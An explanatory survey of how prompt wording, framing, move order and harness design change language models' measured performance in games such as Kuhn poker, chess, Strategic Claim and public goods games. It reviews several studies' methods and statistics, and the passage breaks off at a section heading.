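# How prompt wording changes the measured game play of language models

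## What a prompt contains when a language model plays a game

A large language model takes in and produces text, so it can play a game only if somebody turns the position into words and the model's answer back into a move. Researchers do this often because a game has fixed rules and a result that a computer can score. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) ranks models over ten games, including chess, poker and bargaining, in Game Arena, a standing contest run by Google DeepMind and the competition platform Kaggle. Models are quickly getting better at games. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) reports that leading models could barely beat that card-based adventure game a few months earlier, but now win 90% or more of their runs at its easiest setting and up to 20% at its hardest.

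The *prompt* is all the text a model receives before it chooses a move: instructions, rules, game state, history and advice. The *harness* is the software around the model that writes the prompt, reads the reply, checks the move and passes it to the game. The design of the prompt and harness can raise or lower the same model's score, so when a prompted model beats another player, the result may be partly due to that design. Most experiments on this used models that newer ones have since replaced, and each figure holds only for the model tested.

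### One turn of Kuhn poker

Kuhn poker, a simplified form of poker devised by the mathematician Harold Kuhn, is small enough to explain in full. The deck consists of a Jack, a Queen and a King, with the King highest. Two players each put one chip in the pot and take one card, and the third card stays face down. The first player may check (pass without betting) or bet one more chip. After a check, the second player has the same choice, and if both check, the higher card wins the pot. After a bet, the other player can fold and give up the pot, or call by adding a chip, in which case the higher card wins.

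Suppose the model holds the Queen and its opponent has bet. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MEMO*, a study of prompts that improve through repeated play, print a prompt for exactly this position. The turn runs like this:

1. The game engine, the program that keeps the cards and the chips, passes the state to the harness. The harness writes it out as text: the rules, the model's card, the opponent's bet, and the two moves now open, "[fold]" and "[call]".
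2. The model replies, perhaps with a paragraph of reasoning that ends in "[call]".
3. A parser, a short piece of code in the harness, searches the reply for a move in the agreed form and ignores the rest.
4. The engine checks that the move is legal, adds the chip, compares the cards and goes on to the next hand. If the parser finds no move, or an illegal one, the harness needs a rule for that too: ask again, declare the game lost, or play some substitute.

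*Game Reasoning Arena* (Cipolina-Kun, Nezhurina and Jitsev, 2025) uses the same loop, with Google DeepMind's game library OpenSpiel as the engine. Its prompt asks for a small structured record with the reasoning before the action, so that the model cannot choose first and make up a justification afterwards.

Kuhn poker has a known equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing only their own. In it, the first player bets a King three times as often as a Jack. If the model holds the Queen and calls a bet, it therefore wins two chips one time in four and loses two chips the other three times. Its average loss is one chip, the same as it loses by folding. The equilibrium strategy is to call one time in three, because at that rate the opponent gains nothing by bluffing with a Jack. How well the model plays this position therefore has to be judged by how often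 it calls over many hands, since a single reply is almost no evidence.

### The parts of a prompt

Published game prompts mostly draw on the same stock of parts, though few contain all of them.

| Part | Example for Kuhn poker |
|---|---|
| Role | You are Player 0; or: you are an expert poker player |
| Rules | Three cards, one-chip ante, what each action does |
| State | You hold the Queen; the pot has three chips |
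| Legal moves | Fold or call |
| History | Your opponent bet; you lost the previous hand |
| Advice | Never call with a Jack |
| Output format | Give your move in square brackets |

The content under each heading varies a good deal. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) uses a larger version of Kuhn poker, with three players and twenty cards. Its prompt opens with the expert role and allows only one line of text, giving the move. Cipolina-Kun and colleagues ask for an explanation before the move. This difference probably matters less for a *reasoning model*, which is trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, than for a model that can reason only in its visible reply.

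*LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) measures the effect of such choices directly in chess. In its baseline setting, the model must request the board and the list of legal moves before it moves, and it receives no history. The study then changes one feature at a time, with 30 games per setting against an opponent that moves at random. Scores run from 0 to 100, and 50 means as many wins as losses. When the prompt included the board and the legal moves, OpenAI's o4-mini, at low reasoning effort, rose from 73.3 to 96.7, and xAI's Grok 3 Mini rose from 61.7 to 71.7. When the model had no access to the list of legal moves, Grok 3 Mini fell to 36.7 while o4-mini rose to 86.7. Thirty games leave a wide margin of error, so a ten-point shift may be chance, but the larger shifts are harder to explain that way.

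*LMGAME-BENCH* (2025) tested 13 models on six video games, with and without harness modules that change what the prompt contains. One module turns the screen into a written table of objects, and another stores recent turns and lessons from past failures. The share of runs that beat random play was 60% without these modules (excluding text-only models) and 86.7% with them.

### Wording, framing and added knowledge

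An experimenter can make different kinds of changes to a plain prompt such as "You hold the Queen. Your opponent has bet. Fold or call?"

- A *wording change* alters phrasing, tone or layout and is meant to leave rules, payoffs and information the same: "Card: Q. Opponent: bet. Options: fold / call."
- A *framing change* alters the story, the role or the stated aim around a game whose rules and payoffs stay the same: "You are a trader with a middling asset, and a rival has raised the stakes. Withdraw or match?"
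- *Knowledge injection* adds strategy advice, worked examples or computed deductions that the bare rules do not contain: "You hold the Queen. Your opponent has bet. Against a sound player, call about one time in three." Expert advice for the video game StarCraft II belongs here.

Real prompts do not fit neatly into these categories. Translation should be the most extreme wording change, and the French Kuhn poker prompt in *Skill Issue* (2026) changes nearly every word except the card letters J, Q and K, while keeping the rules the same. But the five poker prompts that Xie and colleagues compared as near-equivalent wordings include one for a gladiator and one for a spy, which is close to a change in framing. Even their plain prompt describes folding as surrendering the hand, which is not a neutral way to describe a move that is often right.

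The line between history and advice is similarly unclear. The Kuhn poker prompt in *MAGE* (2026) has a slot for the model's reflections on past games, and in that study's tic-tac-toe example, the reflection is in effect advice to start in the centre. The prompt in *EpiAgent* (2026) describes types of opponent alongside the rules, although these types are not part of the rules of Kuhn poker. A list of legal moves is trivial to work out in Kuhn poker, but in chess it takes a calculation that some models get wrong.

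Some changes in wording also change the game itself. Under Xie and colleagues' prompt, the player with the most chips after three rounds wins, while under the *MAGE* prompt the goal is to get the most chips over the long run. Only the first goal gives a player who is behind in the last round a reason to gamble, so a difference in scores between these two prompts would not measure sensitivity to phrasing.

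### Ability, disposition and format compliance

A prompt can change a model's play in different ways. One is through *ability*, which is whether the model can find the good move. For example, a player who holds the Jack and faces a bet should fold, because the Jack beats no other card.

*Disposition* is how inclined the model is to bluff, cooperate or take risks when more than one move is defensible. In Kuhn's solution, a first player with the Jack can bluff at any rate from never to one time in three and do equally well against a perfect opponent, provided the rest of the strategy fits. Against an opponent who folds too often, bluffing earns more, so two equally able players can score differently.

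*Format compliance* is whether the reply contains a legal move that the parser can read. A model that works out the right move but omits the required square brackets may still lose the hand.

*ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) scored legality and quality separately on 1,000 chess positions, counting a "top move" as one of the three best according to the chess engine Stockfish. With the legal moves listed in the prompt and reasoning optional, GPT-4.1 gave a legal move in 97.5% of positions and a top move in 25.9%. Without the list, the figures were 71.6% and 29.3%. The list eliminated most illegal moves but did not improve the quality of the moves chosen. With the list, the small model Qwen3-8B went from 9.8% legal moves to 96.2%, but it found a top move 13.4% of the time, compared with 14.8% for a player choosing at random. If only wins were reported, this gain in legal moves could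 look like better chess.

Format errors can affect results more than anything else. In tests by Kolasani and colleagues, models without special reasoning training lost 71.9% of their games against the random mover through instruction-following errors, and only 2.8% by checkmate. In *LUDOBENCH* (2026), which uses positions from the board game Ludo, Qwen-2.5-7B made illegal moves about 40% of the time, too often for its strategy to mean much.

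A language model can make almost entirely legal moves and still play badly. In *Alpha-Kitten*, Ananda Kumar (2026) had two language models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3-30B, play Exploding Kittens, a card game with hidden hands, against agents trained on the game. Both sides received the same information. Only 21 of Gemma's 135,319 moves were illegal, but it lost 6.5 games for each one it won. The strongest move in the game passes an attack back with two extra turns. The trained agents used it in 31.9% of their attacks, Gemma in 3.7% and Qwen in 0.6%, although the prompt included the rule word for word. Ananda Kumar concludes that the models know the rule and rarely use it. They may have missed how strong the move is, or they may have been inclined to avoid it. Telling the models in the prompt that the move is strong would help distinguish between these explanations.

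### Win rates, baselines and ratings

The simplest score is the *win rate*, the share of games a player wins. Studies differ on how they count draws, and Kolasani and colleagues count each as half a win. A fair comparison also swaps seats, because one seat can have an advantage. In Kuhn poker, for example, the second player gains one eighteenth of a chip per hand on average when both sides play perfectly. In games where position matters, Plomecka and colleagues can also replay the same random set-up with the two models exchanged.

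A win rate means little without a *baseline*, the player or method that the result is compared with. The baseline may be a scripted bot, a trained agent, a human, or the same model with a plain prompt. Another common choice is a player that picks legal moves at random, which *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) uses to represent knowing the rules but having no strategy. In *self-play*, a model plays against copies of itself. Xie and colleagues give the two copies different prompts, so any advantage that persists when the copies swap seats must come from the prompts.

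Ratings put many players on one scale. In the Elo system from chess, a player who leads an opponent by D points has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)). A 100-point lead gives an expected score of about 64% of the available total, and a 400-point lead about 91%. Plomecka and colleagues get the same scale from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each player a positive strength and sets the chance that A beats B at a / (a + b). The rating is then 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the strength. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, and in a single snapshot Game Arena sets its weakest model's rating to zero.

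A single number per player cannot represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Ananda Kumar found such cycles in 15% of the trios among the top 20 of 50 trained agents. One of the agents ranked first by games won but eighth by number of opponents beaten.

### One model, several policies

A *policy* is the rule, explicit or not, by which a player turns a situation into a move. Training fixes a model's weights, the numbers inside it, but the weights alone do not fix a policy, because the prompt is part of what they work on. The same weights under two prompts are two policies, and a tournament ranks policies. Xie and colleagues' Kuhn poker results, from two models released in 2024 against the same three opponents, make the point in win rates:

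| Prompt | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 39.1% | 45.3% |
| Chain of thought (reason step by step) | 46.5% | 42.0% |
| Tree of thought (explore several lines) | 51.7% | 42.2% |

Qwen leads under the plain prompt, and GPT-4o-mini leads under the other two. When two models change order because only the prompt changed, this is called a *rank reversal*. A general bonus for better prompts doesn't explain it, because tree of thought raised GPT-4o-mini's score by 12.6 points and lowered Qwen's by 3.1. The part of a score that arises because a prompt suits one model better than another is called *model-prompt interaction*. The size of the effect is uncertain here because results varied widely between runs, and Qwen's small drop may be noise.

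In Game Arena, Plomecka and colleagues fix the prompts and parser versions for each release. They treat a changed harness as a new submission, even if the model inside it is the same.

Credit is harder to divide between a model and its harness when the model wrote the harness. In January, Kenny (2026, *An LLM Beat NetHack*) believed that a model would need a meticulously handmade harness to win NetHack, a dungeon game in which players often know what to do but fail to do it. In September, GPT-6 Astra won on its third attempt, using a harness it had built without any code from Kenny. It also had access to the game's source code. Both the harness and the moves can be credited to Astra, but another model using that harness would benefit from text it had not written.

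## Experiments that change only the wording

If rewording a prompt changes a model's results, any score from a single prompt depends partly on that prompt's wording. But a rewrite can accidentally change the game, and results also vary between runs of an identical prompt. A convincing experiment therefore needs rewrites that keep the original meaning, and repeated runs of the original prompt to measure how much results vary by chance.

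### The five-prompt Kuhn poker tournament

In an appendix to *MEMO*, Xie and colleagues describe five Kuhn poker tournaments that differed only in the prompt. The players were GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini, o3-mini and Qwen3-235B, all released in 2024 or 2025, and each played all the others. The prompts addressed the player as a gladiator, a technical decision system, a sage in a temple, a friend at a games night, and a spy.

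Five tournaments give five rankings, and so ten pairs of rankings to compare. The measure for each comparison was Kendall's tau-b, which depends on how many pairs of models keep their order from one ranking to the other:

tau-b = (C − R) / √((C + R + T₁)(C + R + T₂))

C is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, and R is the number in reversed order. T₁ is the number of pairs tied only in the first ranking, and T₂ is the number tied only in the second.

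Six models make 15 pairs. Without ties, tau is (C − R) / 15, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. If 5 pairs are reversed and 10 keep their order, tau is 5/15, or 0.33. If one of those 10 pairs ties in one ranking, tau falls to 4 / √(15 × 14), or 0.28. Tau can therefore be positive even when many pairs are reversed. With only six models, a value like 0.33 is also weak evidence that two rankings agree at all, since two random orders give 0.33 or more about 23% of the time.

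Xie and colleagues report that tau varied considerably across pairs of prompts and that models often changed rank. They conclude that evaluations should report results for several prompts.

### Differences between the five prompts

Xie and colleagues describe the five prompts as nearly equivalent, but the prompts differ in more than tone. All five name the game, give the order of the cards, set a one-chip ante and three rounds, and list the same four bracketed moves.

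| Prompt | Stated measure of success | Folding | Suggested manner of play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gladiator | The greatest chip holding after all rounds | A tactical retreat | Ruthless, aiming at domination |
| Technical | The highest accumulated value at the end | Liquidating a position | Game-theoretic analysis |
| Spiritual | The most tokens | A sign of wisdom | Patient and mindful |
| Casual | More chips than the other player | Sitting one out | Relaxed |
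| Spy | The maximum of resources | A strategic withdrawal | Psychological warfare and deception |

Only the casual prompt states that the cards are dealt without replacement, so the two players never hold the same card. If one player has the Queen, the other must have the Jack or the King. The other four prompts mention a deck of only J, Q and K, and a model that has learned the rules of Kuhn poker can infer that the cards are dealt without replacement. The casual prompt is also the only one to state that a player may bet only if nobody has bet yet. The study's default prompt includes both rules, so four of the five variants omit information from the original.

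The prompts also set different goals. In the casual prompt, whoever has more chips at the end wins, while the technical and spy prompts can be read as instructions to get as many chips as possible. This difference alone can change when it makes sense to gamble.

Some of the descriptions also hint at how to play. Asking for deception encourages bluffing, and asking for game-theoretic analysis points the model towards equilibrium play. Praising a fold as wise might make a model fold more. Because the framing changes include a little advice, the tournament can't show that phrasing alone changed the models' ranking.

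### The part that chance could play

Xie and colleagues do not report how many games each pairing played in these tournaments, or the result of running one tournament twice with the same prompt. Without that result, readers cannot tell what tau would be if the wording had stayed the same.

Tau could easily be well below 1 even between two tournaments with the same prompt. Suppose each pair of the six models played 50 games, the number used against each opponent in the paper's main experiments. Each model would play 250 games, and its win rate would have a standard error of about three percentage points. Two models whose true win rates were three points apart would finish in the wrong order about one time in four, and would change places between two tournaments with the same prompt more than a third of the time. If all six models were equally good, their order would be random and tau would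 average zero, however the prompts were worded.

The main experiments give another reason to suspect chance. Under the unchanged default prompt, the standard deviation between runs averaged 44.9% of the mean win rate for GPT-4o-mini and 30.1% for Qwen-2.5-7B. Part of this variation comes from the card game Briscola, which both models nearly always lost, so a few extra wins made a large relative difference. Even so, the tournament's published design does not separate the effect of wording from luck, though wording may well have reordered the models.

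### Rewritten prompts in eight games

In an older study, *How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) had ten copies of the same model play eight games from game theory, and scored the play from 0 to 100. They ran the default prompt five times. They also had GPT-4 write four new versions of each prompt, checked these by hand, and ran each one once.

For GPT-3.5, they highlight large effects of wording in three games. In the Public Goods Game, players decide how much to pay into a shared pot. In the Pirate Game, they vote on how to divide gold. In the Diner's Dilemma, they split a restaurant bill equally, which makes it tempting to order the costly dish. Comparing the spread across the five prompts with the spread across the five repeats changes the picture:

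| Game (GPT-3.5) | Standard deviation, same prompt | Standard deviation, five prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Public Goods Game | 8.1 | 11.5 |
| Pirate Game | 7.7 | 14.7 |
| Diner's Dilemma | 2.8 | 23.7 |

With five results on each side, one standard deviation has to be about two and a half times the other for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Among the games the authors single out, only the Diner's Dilemma shows a difference that large. Divide the Dollar, which they do not single out, also does, with standard deviations of 2.4 for the repeats and 8.5 for the five prompts.

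Huang and colleagues ran the same tests on three other models. The individual scores for the Diner's Dilemma are more informative than the spreads. Each score is the percentage of orders that were for the expensive dish, which is the equilibrium choice.

| Model | Default prompt, five runs | Four rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.0 to 6.5 | 3.5, 0.0, 57.0, 18.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 41.5 to 56.0 | 47.5, 34.0, 53.0, 47.0 |
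| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 29.0 to 43.0 | 24.0, 22.0, 18.0, 23.0 |
| GPT-4o | 3.5 to 23.5 | 50.0, 50.0, 33.5, 37.5 |

GPT-4o scored higher under every rewrite than in its best run with the default prompt, while Gemini scored lower under every rewrite than in its worst default run. Gemini outscored GPT-4o in all five default runs, but GPT-4o outscored Gemini under all four rewrites. Chance is unlikely to explain this rank reversal, which is much clearer than any reported for the Kuhn poker tournament. A comparison of standard deviations would have missed it, because each model's score moved in the same direction under every rewrite. However, this is only one game out of eight, chosen here because its pattern is so clear, and all four models are now old.

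The rewrites may not have kept the original meaning. In Guess 2/3 of the Average, players try to name the number closest to two-thirds of the group's average. One rewrite of that prompt describes calculating the median but then refers to "the calculated average", a mistake that the manual check didn't catch. Huang and colleagues suspect that misinformation introduced in rewriting caused some of the damage. A similar mistake in the Diner's Dilemma could explain part of the reversal.

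Using more rewrites makes a result less dependent on any one of them. *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026) gives 40 alternatives for each of its economic games, most of them written by ChatGPT, with the same actions and payoffs as the original. But these alternatives change the scenario and metaphors as well as minor formatting, so a difference in play between two of them could come from either the story or the wording.

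### The order and labels of the moves

The cleanest change is to swap the order in which the moves appear without rewording any sentence. Herr, Acero and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Strategic Decision Makers?*, did this in two games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both betray. In Stag Hunt, two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but a hare is the safe choice for a hunter who doubts the other. The prompts did not name the games and labelled the moves A and B. The experimenters tested 16 combinations of move order, payoffs and stated player preferences, and ran each one 100 times.

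When GPT-4o had to answer Stag Hunt without reasoning, it chose A 25.0% of the time if A was listed first and 73.9% if B was. When it reasoned before answering, the gap was smaller, with figures of 26.9% and 56.7%. GPT-3.5 instead tended to choose the move listed first. Given the number of replies, these gaps are too large to be due to chance.

Herr and colleagues then gave GPT-4o the same games laid out as bullet points and as computer code. In both layouts, the model still did worse, by varying amounts, when the correct move was not the one its biases favoured. Naming the game in the prompt reduced this drop in performance. The authors think the name let GPT-4o draw on what it had learned about these games in training. If so, that prompt changed the information available to the model, not just the wording. The authors conclude that these biases are part of the model and that changing the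 layout will not remove them.

In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) reports a November 2026 experiment on matching pennies. One player, Row, wins more when the two choices match, and the other, Column, wins more when they differ. Row earns a larger prize for matching on one move, called Top, and Foster varied that prize. He used three pairs of letters as labels, assigned each pair to the moves both ways, and listed the moves in both orders. This gave 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 versions of the prompt with identical content. Three open-weight models answered each version 40 times, and three commercial models (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash) answered each version 10 times.

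Foster tested immediate answers, without reasoning, only on the open-weight models, and the labels and order of the moves strongly affected those answers. Gemma 4 chose the move listed first in 78.4% of replies. Qwen3.8 chose a move 29 points less often when its label was J than when it was F, and Nemotron 3.5 chose a move 48 points more often under Z than under W. Foster repeated every version, which made it possible to test whether a single underlying probability could explain all 12 results. The test rejected this in 35 of 36 conditions.

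When the models reasoned first, the payoffs mostly determined their choices. With Row's special prize at four times the other matching prize, all six models, playing Row, chose Top in at least 95% of replies, whatever its label or place in the list. In equilibrium Row should choose Top only half the time, so this play was consistent but not good. Nemotron was an exception as Column, where it still chose the first-listed move 95.5% of the time.

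When the two matching prizes were equal, neither of Row's moves looked better, and the models almost always chose the one listed first. The three commercial models each did so in 348 to 355 of 360 replies, and Gemma did so in all 1,440. Averaged over the 12 versions, each model chose Top about half the time, which looks like equilibrium play. An experiment that used only one order would have shown each model making the same move nearly every time.

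If wording matters most where the payoffs do not settle the choice, its effects should be easy to detect in Kuhn poker, because some decisions with the Queen or the Jack do not affect the average result against an equilibrium opponent. Prompts could therefore change these decisions substantially without changing any model's ability to find a forced win. The changes would still affect results against opponents who make mistakes, as the models in a tournament do.

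### Prompt sensitivity outside games

Much of the research on prompt sensitivity uses question-answering tests, and early studies found large effects. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Sclar and colleagues in which changes to capitals, spaces and separators shifted results significantly. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) cites a large 2024 study by Mizrahi and colleagues that found significant differences in accuracy between versions of a prompt. It also gives an example in which labelling the answer options with numbers instead of letters completely reversed the ranking of four open models on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions.

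Romanou and colleagues tested whether changes in wording also affect stronger models. They altered the questions in six multiple-choice tests and recorded the largest drop in accuracy for each type of alteration. With typos, split words and similar damage, the drop averaged 6.5 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 points for GPT-5, set to minimal reasoning. With paraphrasing, it was only 0.4 points for Opus and 1.2 points or less for the six open-weight models, but 5.7 points for GPT-5. Across all types of alteration, a single change altered the ranking of the open-weight models in 63% of cases.

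They estimate that changes to the prompt account for about half of the variance in whether most open-weight models answer correctly, and for more than a quarter in commercial models. These shares are upper limits, because each prompt was run only once and some of the variation may be chance. The paraphrases may also be unusually easy for models to handle, since GPT-4o wrote them and a model's rewrite tends to standardise the language. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4 for their rewrites, so the effects they measured might also have been larger if people had written them.

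### Whether rigid scoring explains the effect

Hua and colleagues argue that much of this sensitivity comes from how researchers mark answers. A common method compares the probabilities the model gives to the listed options and takes the most probable one as its answer, ignoring the model's written reply. Other methods search the reply for an exact string and mark a correct answer wrong if the phrasing is unexpected. In both cases, a new prompt can change the score without changing the model's ability to answer correctly.

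To test this, they gave seven models 12 versions of each prompt and marked the answers both by the usual rules and with another language model as the judge. For four open models on ARC-Challenge, the average correlation between model rankings under different prompts rose from 0.30 with the rules to 0.92 with the judge. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, it rose from 0.15 to only 0.50. Human markers agreed closely with the judge, but they also found that only 73% of the questions they checked had the same result under all 12 prompts. The models always gave their most likely output, so random sampling does not explain the differences on the other 27%.

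Language models used as judges are also prompted. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared four models under five paraphrases of the judging prompt. When the task was to mark factual answers as correct or incorrect, Kendall's tau between the resulting rankings was only 0.18, and GPT-4o ranged from first to third place.

Once a game engine has a legal move, it counts the chips or declares checkmate in the same way under every prompt, so nobody has to judge whether the move has the right meaning. The closest parallel in the work of Hua and colleagues is MATH, a set of mathematics problems for which their rule-based marking recognises equivalent expressions. The rankings on MATH correlated at 0.96 under either method of marking. A well-built parser should do as well for games, since a legal move is much simpler to recognise than an algebraic expression.

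The objection does apply to the step before the engine, where the parser looks for a move in the model's reply. The five Kuhn poker prompts introduce the same bracketed commands in different ways, such as encrypted protocols for the spy and sacred expressions for the sage. A model that replies in character might leave out the brackets. In Kolasani and colleagues' chess games, failures to follow instructions caused most losses by models without reasoning training. If Xie and colleagues had counted the unreadable and illegal moves under each prompt, readers could tell whether the gladiator and the spy played differently or just worded their replies differently.

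Format errors can't explain every effect of wording in games. Foster collected a fixed number of valid replies for each version of the prompt, and each reply only had to name one of two letters. The order and the labels still changed which letter the models chose.

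## Experiments that change the story or the stated role

A framing change may describe the two players as rival firms or close friends, or tell the model to play cautiously. In an early example, *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (2024), Lorè and Heydari compared the effects of a game's structure and the story around it. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, cite it as evidence that play depends strongly on context and that models differ in how they respond to a game's structure. In their own experiment, framing had a very large effect on one model and almost none on another. Their first release had reported this result incorrectly.

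### A bluffing game described in three ways

In Strategic Claim, two players each receive a private number from 1 to 6. Each then claims to hold that number or a higher one, and sets a threshold. They challenge the other player's claim if it is at or above that threshold. The player with the higher claim earns 3 points, and a tie earns both players 1. A challenger takes 4 points from a player who bluffed, but gives 2 points to a player who was honest. A game lasts ten rounds.

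In February 2026, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 each played this game against copies of themselves, with ten games under each of three prompts. The original prompt is a story about claims and challenges, the formal one describes a mechanism in academic language, and the minimal one gives only the payoffs. The bluff rate covers only the rounds in which a player held a 1, 2 or 3.

| Prompt | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
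|---|---|---|
| Narrative | 8 of 101 (7.9%) | 57 of 97 (58.8%) |
| Formal | 62 of 92 (67.4%) | 56 of 95 (58.9%) |
| Minimal | 67 of 103 (65.0%) | 56 of 97 (57.7%) |

GPT-4o-mini bluffed about eight times as often without the narrative, while Haiku's rate barely changed. Rounds within a game influence each other, so ten games are weaker evidence than 100 separate choices, but GPT-4o-mini's increase is too large to plausibly be due to chance. A test using only the narrative prompt would show Haiku bluffing much more often than GPT-4o-mini, by 51 percentage points. With either of the other prompts, GPT-4o-mini bluffed slightly more often, though that difference could be due to chance.

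The story may have changed Haiku's play even though its average bluffing rate stayed steady. In the tenth round, Haiku bluffed in 2 of 9 cases under the narrative prompt, 4 of 10 under the formal one and 7 of 10 under the minimal one. These samples are too small to establish a trend, but an average over ten rounds could hide one. Haiku's rate also differed in the study's main experiment, where it played mostly against other models and bluffed 73.2% of the time.

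### Other differences between the prompts

The three prompts differ in content as well as style. Pechon-Elkins and Chun point out that only the narrative version uses the word "bluff", and that it includes a worked example of bluffing. GPT-4o-mini bluffed least with this version, although an example might be expected to encourage bluffing. Perhaps the word "bluff" marks the move as dishonest and the model's training discourages dishonesty, but the experiment did not test this.

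The prompts also show the legal claims differently. The narrative version always gives the range as 1 to 6 and adds that a claim cannot be lower than the true number. The other two print the range for that round, so a player with a 2 reads that claims from 2 to 6 are allowed. Printing the round's range draws attention to the higher claims and could produce bluffs without any strategy. A player who picked a legal claim at random would bluff 79% of the time with a low number, because most of the legal claims are bluffs.

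Separating these explanations would require varying the story, the word and the displayed range independently, which makes eight prompts with two options for each. The paper does not include that experiment, so its results show that the prompt changed GPT-4o-mini's bluffing but not which part of the prompt caused the change.

### The retracted result

According to the first release of the study, in March 2026, neither model ever bluffed under the formal or minimal prompt. The researchers took this to mean that reframing the game eliminated bluffing.

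The zeros came from a bug in their analysis. The code read its observations from a round-history field that was missing from the logs for the two rewritten prompts, so it reported a bluff rate of 0.0 instead of missing data. Pechon-Elkins and Chun later recomputed the rates from the game's record of results and withdrew the claim. Cut-off replies spoiled other parts of their study, but in this test only one of 1,200 moves failed their check against the models' raw replies.

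The corrected data contain 387 rounds in which a player held a low number under one of the rewritten prompts. Finding no bluffs in that many chances was suspicious, especially with two different models.

### Bluffing more and playing better

The change in GPT-4o-mini's bluff rate is a change of disposition, and it counts as better or worse play only relative to a stated optimum. Pechon-Elkins and Chun also had to correct their optimum. In their first release, they gave 34% as the best bluff rate on low numbers, but they had derived it from payoffs that the game did not use. Measured against 34%, removing the narrative took GPT-4o-mini from 26 points too low to more than 30 points too high. They have since solved the real game and found an equilibrium with a bluff rate of two-thirds, which makes the model's rate 59 points too low with the narrative and almost exactly right without it.

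Even so, the improvement in play may be slight. In this equilibrium, a player with a 1 or a 2 always bluffs and a player with a 3 never does, and claims of 3, 4, 5 and 6 are equally common. Suppose a player with a 1 claims 6 against an equilibrium opponent:

- The claim beats the opponent's three times in four and ties once in four, which is worth 3 × 3/4 + 1 × 1/4 = 2.5 points.
- The opponent challenges a claim of 6 nine times in sixteen, which costs 4 × 9/16 = 2.25 points.

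The bluff therefore gains 0.25 points on average. An honest claim of 1 gains nothing, because it always loses the comparison and opponents never challenge it. Players hold a 1 or a 2 in a third of rounds, so a player who never bluffs gives up about 0.8 points over ten rounds. Two equilibrium players average 13.75 points each over ten rounds. Whether to bluff matters more against opponents who make mistakes. The best plan against a player who never challenges is to claim 6 every time, and the best plan against one who always challenges is to never bluff.

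A bluffing rate near two-thirds also doesn't prove that a model is following the equilibrium. In the main experiment, Haiku bluffed 50% of the time with a 1, 82% with a 2 and 88% with a 3, although the equilibrium player is always honest with a 3.

### A public goods game that a new story hardly changed

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found that changing the story affected play much less in a different game. Seven copies of a model play 15 rounds. In each round, every copy receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a common pot, which the game multiplies by 1.6 and divides equally among the group. The copies can also choose between a group whose members can spend tokens to reward or punish each other and a group without that option.

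The authors ran the models in early 2025 and found large differences between them. Llama-3.3-70B contributed an average of 18.7 tokens per round. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4, and gave five tokens or fewer in 69% of its decisions. The authors then gave these two models a narrative version of the prompt, which calls the other players community members. They report that Llama's sustained cooperation and o1-mini's defection largely persisted.

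This evidence of no effect is weaker than the bluffing game's evidence of a large effect. A pattern can stay the same even if the average contribution changes by a few tokens. The seven copies in a game also see and respond to each other's contributions, so a game is closer to one observation than to seven. Even the study's main figures come from at most five games per model. Both models in the check already had strong tendencies, which may have left little room for the story to change them. The check did not include GPT-4o-mini, which also played the public goods game.

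The standard prompt deliberately gives the players no goal, so it doesn't settle which model played better. In a group of seven, each token a player contributes returns about 0.23 tokens to that player. If players can't reward or punish each other, one who cares only about their own payoff should contribute nothing, and o1-mini often reasoned this way. But the Llama copies earned 46.8 tokens each per round, against 39.8 for the o1-mini copies. Llama was better at raising the group's earnings, though o1-mini's free-riding was correct for a player who wants to do best whatever the others do.

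### Friends, firms and nations

Lorè and Heydari returned to framing with a larger experiment in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026). Four small open-weight models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, played four two-player games: the Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt, Snowdrift and Harmony. In Snowdrift, each player prefers to leave the work to the other, but both do worst if neither does it. In Harmony, each player always does better by cooperating.

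Each game had six settings, in which the players were neutral agents, heads of competing firms, company heads negotiating environmental policy, close friends, colleagues on a project, or representatives of two nations. In half of the matches, the players exchanged a short, non-binding message before each move. The researchers ran 100 ten-round matches for each combination and measured how often a player switched moves from one round to the next.

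Messages cut the average switching rate from 63.8% to 18.9%. They made play steadier in every game and setting for Qwen 2.5 and Granite 3.3, but their effect on Gemma 2 and Falcon 3 depended on the story. In five combinations of model, game and setting, messages made play significantly less steady. All five involved friends or colleagues, so an experiment with only the neutral setting would have missed them.

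Lorè and colleagues' tables do not show whether the models cooperated more with friends than with rival firms. On their measure, a player who always cooperates and one who always defects both count as perfectly steady, and they pool their figures for the moves themselves over all six settings.

The models were also weak players. Without messages, Qwen switched moves 99.8% of the time in Harmony, although one move always earns more points. The authors suggest that it could have been avoiding repeating its last move. The prompts may have made play worse, because all six settings include a warning that the other player's pursuit of points "may come at your expense", which is never true in Harmony. Results from such models are a poor guide to how current models respond to a story.

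### Personas and grudges in Ludo

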